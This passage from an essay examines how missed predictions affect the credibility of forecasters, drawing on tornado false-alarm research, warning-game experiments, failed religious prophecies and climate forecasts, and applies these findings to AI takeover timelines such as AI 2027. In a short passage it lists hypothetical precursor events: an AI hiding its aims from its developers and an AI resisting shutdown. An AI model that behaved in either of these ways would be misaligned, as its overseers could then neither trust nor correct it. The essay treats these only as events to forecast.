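Those experts were mostly what he called hedgehogs, people who explain everything with one big idea. Foxes, who combine many small ones, forecast better and changed their minds more. After a surprise, foxes moved 59% as far as Bayes's theorem required and hedgehogs only 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. At those rates, if an expert's confidence in their own theory should fall from 50% to 33%, a fox would stop at about 40% and a hedgehog at 47%. Few of either kind had asked themselves how likely the event was if their own theory was false, which is the *q* needed in the formula to work out how much a miss should change confidence.

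A forecaster who pleads that only the timing was wrong may be right. *Long range subjective probability* notes that accuracy in Tetlock's study fell as events became more distant, so getting the year wrong is a common and forgivable mistake. But a forecaster who knows that distant dates are hard to predict can spread the probability over more years beforehand. The invented forecaster put 35% on "later or never" and can point to it in 2032. Someone who said 90% by 2031 chose not to leave that much room for error, and is asking for it only afterwards. It also helps to ask forecasters which future date, if missed, they would count as a failure, and whether they would excuse a sceptic who had been wrong by the same number of years.

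### Why a takeover forecast can't earn credit by coming true

The gains and losses in the formula balance only if someone is around to record the gains. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the forecaster, and after a takeover that left people alive, a good reputation would be of little use. So anyone able to judge a takeover forecast has so far only seen it fail. Yudkowsky's bet that the world will end by 2030 could hurt his reputation if he loses, but it couldn't help if he wins.

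Trust in a forecaster should fall only a little when the risk they stated was small. If a forecaster puts the chance of takeover at 2% a year, a reader who starts with 50% trust in them should lower it to 45% after ten safe years and 35% after thirty. It would be a mistake to conclude that a competent forecaster's prediction would have come true within thirty years, because thirty safe years were more likely than not even if the 2% was exactly right.

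Warnings can also prevent what they predict, as one commenter on the wolf post observed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of disaster if nobody acts and 10% if governments take certain precautions. If governments take them and no disaster follows, the relevant *p* is 10%, so trust should fall from 50% to 47%. A listener who remembers only the first number will cut their trust to 33%. The forecaster can claim the smaller penalty only by having published both numbers beforehand, because anyone can say afterwards that the precautions worked.

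A forecaster can earn credit by predicting events that would happen on the way to a takeover and leave people able to notice them. Examples include SAR, an AI that hides its aims from its developers, and an AI that resists being shut down outside a test. If such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 60% should gain a factor of four in credibility relative to a rival who gave it 15%. That credit doesn't fully transfer to the takeover forecast, since someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will turn on people.

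## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Calculations of how much trust people should lose after a false alarm assume that they reason well, but real listeners may lose far more trust than they should, or hardly any. Tornado warnings are useful for studying the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service, which issues them, counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The share of warnings that are false, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. If the cry-wolf effect is real, people who live where the ratio is high should shelter less often, and tornadoes should kill more of them.

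### Tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had cut deaths by 4–11%. A strength of this work is that death counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but Simmons and Sutter couldn't tell whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

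Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 severe-weather events to find out what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

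Yet almost two-thirds of the same people rated false alarms in their area as rare, at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. The actual ratio didn't predict their ratings. This is a problem for the cry-wolf theory, because it's hard to see how people could lose trust over false alarms they don't think happened. The interviews also came from only 17 counties, so any other difference between places like the Bronx and rural Oklahoma could have produced the result. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged significant caution.

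In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents of one region and found that those who thought warnings were often wrong trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were in turn less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Respondents' impressions of how often warnings were wrong partly reflected the actual record where they lived.

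*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) provides the main evidence that false alarms don't make people ignore later warnings, based on four surveys with 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Respondents estimated the false-alarm share at 39% on average, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have protected themselves, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

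Lim and colleagues also asked how people react to false alarms. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. People reported feeling much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, but not more anger.

### Why the field studies disagree

One reason is that so few warnings in the southeastern counties were correct. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. When nearly all warnings are false, a few more may not change how people respond, and a survey there can't show how people would behave if most warnings were correct. Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the whole country over 19 years, so their data varied more.

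The researchers also measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done a few weeks earlier, and Ripberger and colleagues asked how people would respond to a hypothetical warning. People who say they would follow the next warning may not do so.

Where people live complicates all of these studies. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) point out in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* that location is related to warning accuracy, income, background risk and attitude to risk. Researchers can adjust for only some of these differences. Sheltering may also lead people to perceive more false alarms, because someone who goes to the basement at every siren has more reason to remember the times when nothing happened. That could explain why people who perceived more false alarms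 also sheltered more. Lim and colleagues called this result puzzling and did not settle on an explanation.

People also differ in what they mean by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them thought the forecasters had lied. About 7% meant siren tests and malfunctions. Two neighbours who received the same warnings could therefore count very different numbers of false alarms and blame the forecaster for very different things.

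False alarms probably make people respond somewhat less to later warnings, since the study of deaths and the study of recent behaviour both suggest this. But the effect isn't large or consistent enough to show up everywhere, and none of these studies can prove that false alarms caused it.

### When is a warning worth giving?

A forecaster could avoid false alarms by never warning anyone, so the useful question is how many are worth having. Meteorologists answer it with the cost-loss rule. Suppose that protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *P*. The expected loss without protection is *P* × *L*, so protection is worth buying if

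*P* > *C* / *L*.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) compares the cost of an alarm with the loss from an attack in Aesop's fable. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. A wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs it $600. The alarm costs a tenth as much as the attack, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of one. If he warned only when the chance was close to 10%, about nine in ten of his warnings would be false, even though he was right to give them.

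By the same rule, if precautions against an AI disaster would cost a twentieth as much as the disaster, they are worth taking whenever its probability is above 5%.

The rule assumes that everyone obeys the warning, but in Roulston and Smith's model, false alarms make people less likely to respond. In the simplest version, the share of villagers who respond equals the boy's threshold for warning, so 10% come if he warns at a 10% chance of a wolf and everyone comes if he waits until he is certain. His estimates are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes wolves unrealistically common but simplifies the mathematics. With the costs assumed for the fable, the model gives these averages.

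| When the boy warns | Villagers who respond | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Above a 10% chance | All | $57 |
| Above a 10% chance | 10% | $276 |
| Above a 59% chance | 59% | $199 |

If false alarms make villagers less likely to respond, the boy does best to cry wolf only when he thinks a wolf is more likely than not. He then gives no warning on days when the chance is even, but enough villagers come when he does call to make up for the wolves he misses. Roulston and Smith noticed that Britain's weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the ordinary rule, but would make sense if people are impatient with false alarms.

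The advantage of keeping quiet until confident shrinks in the more realistic versions of the model. Raising the warning threshold helps most when confident forecasts are common and people are only moderately impatient with false alarms. When confident forecasts are rare and people ignore anything short of near-certainty, raising it lowers the average cost by less than 5%. Forecasts of an AI disaster look more like this second case, so the forecaster would gain little by waiting, and might never become confident in time. The model also makes an assumption about how quickly people stop responding, which Roulston and Smith admit is poorly understood. They would rather have forecasters publish the probability and let each listener decide when to act.

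### Salting the roads

Experiments let researchers control how many false alarms people get. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports one in which students played the manager of a company that salts roads in winter. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. On each of 60 nights, the students saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

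Most of the students also got advice from a computer. For some, it recommended salt once the chance of freezing reached 10%, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of those who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students. The compliance score in the table compares the choices of students who got advice with those of students who saw only the temperature forecast, so a score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

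| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

There was a moderate cry-wolf effect. With both kinds of advice combined, compliance was 1.16 among students who got 29 false alarms in 45 warnings and 1.05 among those who got 38 in 56. Some of that drop may have been sensible. When the chance of freezing was 10%, students were right to ignore the computer's advice to spend $1,000, because the expected loss it would avoid was only $500.

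Cutting false alarms didn't help much either. Students whose computer warned at a 30% chance of freezing complied no more than those whose computer warned at 20%. At 40%, the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students stopped paying attention to it even though it gave the fewest false alarms.

Adding the probability worked better. Among students whose computer warned at 20%, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920, so the probability removed almost half of the avoidable cost. It also seemed to raise trust, though that difference could have been due to chance.

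The online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave a similar result. Members of the British public decided over ten imaginary seasons how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. For one randomly chosen group, about 57% of warnings were expected to be false, compared with 28% for people with accurate forecasts. The first group paid less for protection when a warning came, but the probability in the forecast, which people continued to follow, had a much larger effect. A third group often got extreme seasons without any warning. They paid more for protection afterwards, whether or not the forecast warned them.

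### Advice to leave the usual course

Giving a probability helps more with some kinds of advice than with others. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played a game of 100 rounds. In each round, they could either risk losing 100 tokens or pay to remove the risk. Protection cost 25 tokens for some players and 75 for others. All of them knew that the chance of a loss averaged 50% across the game, so someone with no other information should always buy protection at 25 and never at 75. Bolton and Katok call this choice the status quo action.

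A forecast was useful when it gave players a reason to change what they would otherwise have done. Players with cheap protection should have skipped it when the chance of a loss was below 25%, and players with expensive protection should have bought it when the chance was above 75%. Some players saw only the probability for each round, some saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and some saw both. The table shows how often players made the better choice.

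| Better choice | Recommendation only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual course, protection costs 25 | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Usual course, protection costs 75 | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Departure, protection costs 25 | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Departure, protection costs 75 | 62% | 88% | 82% |

Telling players what to do worked slightly better than giving them a probability at keeping them on the usual course, but much worse at getting them to leave it. Risk aversion can't explain this, because the pattern was the same whether leaving the usual course meant taking a risk or avoiding one.

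Bolton and Katok think false alarms explain much of why players ignore forecasts that recommend departing from their usual course. When a forecast proves wrong, players trust the next one less and fall back on what they would have done without it. If the next forecast recommends the usual course, they follow it anyway, so the lost trust doesn't show. If it recommends a departure, falling back means ignoring it. Bolton and Katok estimate that with each earlier wrong forecast, the odds that players would follow a recommendation to depart fell by about 7% when they could see the probability, and by about 10% when they had only the recommendation. Practice at the game partly offset this.

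After a false alarm, people lose more trust in a flat recommendation than in a probability because the recommendation sounds certain. "Take the cost" is wrong if no loss follows, while "80% chance of a loss" leaves a 20% chance of that outcome. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained to players how the recommendation followed from the probability. This slowed the loss of trust a little but didn't significantly increase how often players took the advice.

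Warnings about AI nearly always ask people to depart from what they would normally do, by slowing development, passing new laws or changing careers. A campaigner who says "AGI is coming in 2027, so act now" without giving a probability is using the kind of warning that false alarms damaged most in this game. However, the players were students with a few dollars at stake, and nobody was trying to talk them out of following the advice.

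### Are AI dates like weather warnings?

Lim and colleagues surveyed people in counties that averaged about 13 tornado warnings over five years, and each warning was soon over. The students in the road-salting study got feedback 60 times in one sitting. Predicted AI dates are few and take years to pass, so nobody can learn a false-alarm ratio from them in the same way.

People respond differently to one false alarm than to many, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre. If they understand why the first happened, they usually respond just as well to the next warning. This may protect AI forecasters at first, but someone who remembers Hinton's advice about radiologists could see an uneventful 2027 as the latest in a series of false alarms.

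Tornadoes and frost also happen often enough to remind people why warnings exist. In LeClerc's experiment, for example, the roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. There has been no AI takeover to give people the same reminder.

People could also lose more by acting on a false alarm about AI than on a false tornado warning. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour, and people are relieved when they come out. Someone who gave up a career because of an AI forecast is less likely to feel grateful when nothing happens.

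A failed earthquake prediction is in some ways a closer comparison to AI timelines than the weather is. Iben Browning, a climatologist with no formal training in seismology, gave a 50-50 chance of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States during five days in early December 1990 (Southeast Missourian, *The Iben Browning prediction 10 years later and still we wait*). National media covered the prediction and there was minor panic, but no earthquake came. Even so, the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. Ten years later, the Southeast Missourian told readers that the threat of a massive earthquake remained.

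People still took the earthquake risk seriously after Browning's date passed without an earthquake, which is encouraging for people who warn about AI. But geologists had their own reasons to worry about the fault, so people could easily dismiss Browning and still believe the geologists. *AI 2027* comes from people much closer to the centre of their field, so the public may find it harder to separate them from everyone else who warns about AI.

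Audiences can also react in opposite ways to the same failed prediction. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, asked people how believable they found news reports about an earthquake prediction. As time passed, some found the reports less believable, some found them more believable and others didn't change their minds, so an average could hide these differences.

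The experiments give a good reason to publish probabilities, but the players saw every number directly. News readers often don't, as the headlines of January 2026 showed. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on an effective altruism forum, illustrates the result with villagers who run out, find nothing and complain that the boy said there was a wolf.

### Near misses

Weather forecasters disagree about what to call a partly correct warning. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the National Weather Service still counts a false alarm, though residents may not. Some of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed didn't consider a warning a false alarm if the storm had really threatened them, and many brought up blame without being asked. They cared whether the forecaster had good reason to warn them, which the official count doesn't measure.

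A dispute of this kind could easily arise at the end of 2027. If AI is by then doing most of the research at the leading companies but still falls short of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, supporters of the forecast would call it a near miss and critics would call it a false alarm. People can check a tornado's path to see whether a warning was nearly right, but supporters and critics of the AI forecast might not agree on how close the companies had come.

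Mackie advises agencies to explain false alarms and near misses afterwards, because people accept repeated ones more readily when they know the context. AI forecasters' explanations will be more convincing if they have said beforehand what would count as almost right. Otherwise they will sound like the experts in Tetlock's study who insisted that their predictions had almost come true.

A near miss may make people more careful or less. Someone whose house is spared by a storm that hits the next street might buy a storm shelter, or might decide that storms aren't as bad as forecasters claim. Similarly, if very capable AI arrives roughly when forecast and a year passes without a disaster, the public could conclude that the forecasters were wrong about the danger, even though they predicted the technology correctly.

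## What happened to religious and environmental movements whose dates passed?

Some people have given up jobs and savings because a prophet told them when the world would end, and researchers have studied what these believers did when the date passed. The best-known study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is a study of the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 the messages told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. Charles Laughead, a university doctor and one of her main followers, lost his job that December for promoting her teachings. The group waited at Martin's house through the night of 20 December,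 but no saucer came. Before dawn she wrote down a new message, which said the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers had been turning most reporters away, but now they telephoned the newspapers themselves.

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter had joined the group by posing as believers. They claimed that after the prophecy failed, the members became more convinced and began seriously seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. The researchers attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with the facts or with another belief. Someone who has sacrificed a career to a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was wrong, and winning converts makes it seem right.

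*When Prophecy Fails* lists five conditions that must all hold for believers to become more fervent after a prediction fails. They must be deeply convinced and have made sacrifices that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail clearly, and the believers must recognise that it has failed. They also need support from other believers. If the theory is right, a missed date could make a movement more vocal and more certain just as outsiders stop listening.

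### What the researchers' notes show

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compares the book with the researchers' notes, some newly unsealed, and with magazines of the time. He argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

Martin's group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. From April 1954, Martin reported messages from aliens telling her to spread the news. Laughead sent the prophecy to more than 50 editors and publishers. The magazine *Roundhouse* ran it in September and a sequel in October, although the book says that apparently none of the recipients printed it. The researchers' notes describe members working hard to persuade five visiting boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

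Kelly also found that the book interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a salesman came to offer Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book describes this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the first saucer had failed to appear, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book cites as an example of the group's new zeal.

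The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected aliens to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted instead. Within two years Martin told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a catastrophe. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They collected her teachings in 24 volumes, in which she never defends the prophecy or the message that explained its failure.

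The most damaging evidence concerns the night the saucer failed to come. Martin believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him Brother Henry. Riecken mocked her first explanation for the saucer's absence and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he himself had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin began writing the message that explained away the failed prophecy.

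Other observers interfered too. One invented a dream about being saved from a flood and faked messages from aliens. Martin took the mysterious arrival of such newcomers as a sign that she was right. The researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Nobody can know what the real believers would have done without them.

### Does Kelly overstate his case?

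Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow, pointing out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also doubted that the flaws in one study weakened the theory of cognitive dissonance much.

QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a repost of a column by psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, defends the theory more strongly. Harmon-Jones writes that thousands of experiments have tested the theory, and that it never predicted that a failed belief would always grow stronger or stay stronger permanently. In one cited study, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed in his divinity more firmly.

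These replies defend the theory better than the book. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads stayed "firm, unshaken and lasting", and a few days of calling newspapers is too little evidence for that. But Kelly goes too far in saying that every major claim in the book is false. He accepts that members kept believing for several days, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. Martin's remark about not being picked up physically is also closer to a reinterpretation than a confession. She and the Laugheads dropped the date but kept their belief in aliens.

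### Later groups

Researchers who looked for the same reaction in other groups mostly failed to find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied the Church of the True Word, a Christian sect that expected a nuclear attack. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) reports that of 135 believers who entered fallout shelters, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They remained firm in their beliefs and said God had been testing them, but they made no effort to win converts, although they had many chances. Kelly cites Hardyck and Braden's study as evidence against both lasting conviction and recruiting, but by this account the believers kept their conviction.

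Balch and colleagues observed a failed prophecy firsthand. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Montana who led a small Baha'i sect, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters, and some had run up large bills preparing. Jensen had staked his authority on the date, writing that any religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. The sect met all five conditions in *When Prophecy Fails*.

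People in the sect's community shelter said almost nothing when 5:55 passed. That evening a large group went out to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the predicted date of the war to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, and later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". Some followers who had seemed convinced now said they had always had doubts.

About 80 people attended the sect's feast on the eve of the predicted war. Only 36 believers came on 16 May, and by late September attendance had fallen to 11. When Jensen urged members to hand out his book, nobody took a copy. But poor attendance didn't always mean lost faith, as only four committed believers in Jensen's home city of Missoula had left after six months. In the other three states almost everyone had left, including the whole Arkansas group.

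Members were recruiting again by 1982, though the active group was still small and the keenest recruiters had joined after the failure. Jensen also kept naming dates, and by 1995 he had set twenty for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it.

Jehovah's Witnesses have also predicted the end of the world several times. According to Kelly, Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review found that the Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg found that a failed prophecy about 1975 hurt recruiting by Dutch Witnesses. The later studies show fairly consistently that a missed date doesn't lead to a burst of recruiting. Their findings about belief are more mixed. Belief stayed firm in the True Word shelters but collapsed among Jensen's followers outside Montana.

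### Do most groups survive?

For decades, scholars of new religions thought that groups usually survived a failed prophecy. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton (1985) argued that prophecy seldom fails in the eyes of committed believers. A date is only one part of their faith, and they can fall back on the rest of it, along with their friends and rituals. They usually decide that the event did happen, but in an invisible, spiritual form.

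Melton's main example is the Universal Link, a network of groups that expected a revelation involving "nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Its members had hoped for something spectacular and were disappointed. A year later one of them was writing about a great outpouring of cosmic energy over the previous twelve months, a claim that nobody could disprove.

Lorne Dawson's 1999 review was more critical of *When Prophecy Fails*. He warned against relying on a single group with so many researchers in it, and thought the book overemphasized recruiting. But he agreed that many groups survive failed prophecies.

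Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that survivorship bias misled these scholars. They could interview a surviving group's members and read its books, but a group that collapses may leave nothing to study. Suppose 100 groups set dates and 80 of them collapse. If scholars notice all 20 survivors but only 8 of the groups that collapsed, they will study 28 groups and find that 71% survived, when the true figure is 20%.

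Some groups counted as survivors had not survived. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as one. Kelly reports that of Melton's five examples of survival, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members and the fate of another can't be checked. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor, although it was defunct according to his own source. Kelly concludes from the published cases that the most common outcome is that the group ends.

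Kelly makes a good case that groups survive less often than the reviews suggested, but it is harder to show that the missed dates caused the groups to end. Many small groups don't last long anyway, and Kelly quotes a historian who found that some local flying-saucer clubs lasted only a few months. Measuring the effect of a missed date would require comparing these groups with similar ones that never set a date.

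### Which groups last

Kelly finds that groups do better if they base their prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on a leader's private revelations, probably because members can blame the leader's interpretation and keep trusting the authority. William Miller used the Bible to predict that Christ would return in the 1840s, and *When Prophecy Fails* says that his movement had virtually disappeared by spring 1845. Melton objects that the movement has several million followers today. Martin's followers had little reason beyond her word to expect the flood. Jensen's followers in Missoula could turn to Baha'i teachings more than a century old, and they began to say they had paid too much attention to the war and too little to living well.

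It also seems to help if a leader quickly explains the failed prediction while members are together, as Balch and colleagues concluded from comparing three groups.

| | Martin's group | Church of the True Word | Jensen's sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where members waited | Mostly in one house | Shelters linked by intercom | Shelters and homes in four states |
| How they heard the explanation | From Martin, within hours | From leaders in the shelters | By word of mouth, in changing versions |
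| Belief afterwards | Disputed | Firm | Badly shaken |

Jensen had no plan for contacting his followers, and the Missoula group didn't meet for more than two weeks. By the time he gave them a clear task, they were already quarrelling and drifting away. But the comparison is weaker now than in 1983, because its account of Martin's group came from *When Prophecy Fails*. That leaves two groups, which also differed in many other ways.

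How a movement explains a failed prediction matters, as well as how quickly it does so. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would give birth to a divine child. No baby came, and she died within weeks of losing the symptoms of pregnancy. Melton describes how a disciple, George Turner, kept most of her followers by telling them that the child had gone straight to heaven. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820. When this prediction also failed, he lost his credibility to a rival who said only that the child would return after an indefinite period of testing.

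Giving up dates helped the movement survive, but it also meant that no event could prove its followers wrong. A claim that can't be tested may be enough to hold a religion together, but a forecaster can't rely on one to convince sceptics.

### Dates for environmental collapse

Environmental warnings are a closer comparison to AI timelines, because the people who make them usually claim to be reasoning from evidence and want to persuade the general public. Such warnings have a long record of missed dates. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but far fewer did.

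*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate-related apocalypse. The dates of 48 had passed by 2020, and 43% of all 79 mentioned no uncertainty. Older and newer predictions alike put the disaster about 20 years away. Anyone who had followed these warnings for decades would have good reason to doubt a new one with the same timeline.

The 48 failed forecasts are weak evidence that no catastrophe will happen, because a correct forecast might have left no one alive to count it. The same problem applies to forecasts of an AI takeover. The fixed 20-year horizon is more informative, since it suggests that forecasters chose dates near enough to feel urgent but too far off to check easily. But different people made these forecasts, so the pattern can't show that any one of them kept moving a date.

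Not all AI forecasts keep AGI the same distance away. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was roughly 52 years away in 2018, by the AI Futures Project's own rough reconstruction, and about five years away in January 2026. His forecast may still be wrong.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters, and that forecasts mentioning it had a smaller presence online. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against scientists. Their result doesn't prove that hedging made forecasts less visible, since celebrities may hedge less and attract more coverage for other reasons. Either way, the public is likely to see more of the overconfident forecasts and judge everyone's record by them.

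They infer that credibility suffers, and think climate scientists who try to appear unanimous may make a catastrophe seem more serious but make themselves less believable. Surveys of trust only partly support the idea that extreme forecasts have discredited the field. For years, surveys by Yale and George Mason universities have found that most Americans trust climate scientists as a source of information about global warming, even after decades of missed dates, though Democrats are much more likely to do so than Republicans.

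The surveys can't show whether trust would have been higher without the missed dates. The divide between the parties may have many causes, and people who already distrust climate scientists may collect failed predictions to justify their distrust. A better study would follow the same people before and after a well-known date passed, and compare those who had heard the prediction with those who hadn't.

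Climate scientists may also have kept the public's trust because much of their work doesn't depend on a predicted date of collapse. The world has kept warming, as they said it would. Someone can laugh at an activist's failed deadline and still believe the temperature record, just as people near the New Madrid fault could dismiss Iben Browning and still believe geologists. Missing a deadline for action, such as the 2030 emissions target, doesn't disprove the warning behind it.

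In *Climate Catastrophe*, Joe Davidson and Luke Kemp defend imagining the worst that climate change could do. There is a good case for this even if every dated prediction of collapse has failed. A city can plan for a flood that would overwhelm its defences without knowing the year it might come, and it will plan badly if it considers only the most likely flood. But this justifies studying terrible outcomes, not announcing when one will happen without saying how likely it is.

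### Are AI forecasters like doomsday groups?

People who expect AGI soon are in some ways similar to the groups that waited for a flood or a war. Some have changed careers because of their beliefs, and many spend much of their time with people who agree with them. Both make it harder to admit a mistake.

Melton reports that Zygmunt found three ways in which groups adapt to a failed prophecy: they set a new date, blame something that interfered, or claim that the prophecy came at least partly true. Jensen tried versions of all three. An AI forecaster could likewise move the date, blame regulation for the delay, or say that existing AI already counts as AGI. Martin claimed that her group had saved the world. Similarly, *Consider chilling out in 2028* expects people to say that *AI 2027* kept its own prediction from coming true by becoming famous.

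Importantly, these claims about AI differ in that they could be true, and outsiders can check some of them. A government could slow AI down, and laws or cancelled projects would be evidence that it had. Nobody could check whether Martin's followers had spread enough light to stop a flood. It also matters whether the forecaster named the exception in advance. In August 2026, more than a year before the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project said that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows development. Jensen's date had already passed when he explained that the war had to wait for 144,000 recruits.

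Martin's followers could test her messages only by waiting to see whether the flood came. AI 2027 included a published model, and critics found serious faults in it within months. In 2025, new evidence also led the forecasters to adopt later dates. Martin and Jensen kept to their dates until the predictions failed.

A forecaster differs from a prophet in relying on evidence that could have turned out otherwise and that outsiders can use to correct the forecast. Publishing reasons isn't enough, since Jensen published long books of evidence drawn from the Bible and the pyramids. The AI 2027 group did less well on the second criterion in November 2026, when it relied on METR's report on Anthropic, because outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind that report.

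Forecasters can also admit mistakes, which prophets rarely do. Of the charismatic Christian prophets who wrongly predicted that Donald Trump would keep the presidency, 7% said they had been wrong and apologised, while 10% stayed silent, according to Religion Watch's *Charismatic prophets show few signs of recanting after failed prophecies*. Some said that Trump had become president in heaven. Lifland and Kokotajlo, by contrast, graded their own scenario and published the poor results. The cases aren't quite equivalent, since it is easier to admit that a predicted benchmark score was too high than that a prophecy didn't come from God.

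Jensen predicted the exact minute, so when he was wrong, his followers had to choose between the facts and his authority. Kokotajlo's original forecast gave substantial probability to 2027 passing without AGI, so that outcome wouldn't have contradicted what he believed. The theory in *When Prophecy Fails* therefore gives little reason to expect him to become more fervent if that happened.

The group's newer forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 carries more credibility risk, but it still allows for the possibility that SAR won't arrive that year. Some readers may be more certain than the forecasters. A person who has left a career because "AGI is coming in 2027" has made the kind of sacrifice Festinger and his colleagues described, whatever probability the forecasters published.

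Studies of failed prophecy mostly examine whether believers kept believing. They cover people who were never committed in much less detail, though a forecaster who wants new laws needs to know how those people react. Melton points out that outsiders had already rejected a group's beliefs before its prophecy failed, so the failure only confirmed their opinion. Unlike those outsiders, most people who hear about AI timelines are neither firm believers nor firm sceptics.

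The people at the edges of Jensen's sect are probably the nearest match. Some of the 80 people at the feast before his date were friends and relatives who knew little about his teachings, and none of them came back. A movement could therefore keep its core members after a missed date and still lose the wider audience it was trying to reach. But these people had come to a farewell dinner held because the world was expected to end, and some may have gone only to please a relative.

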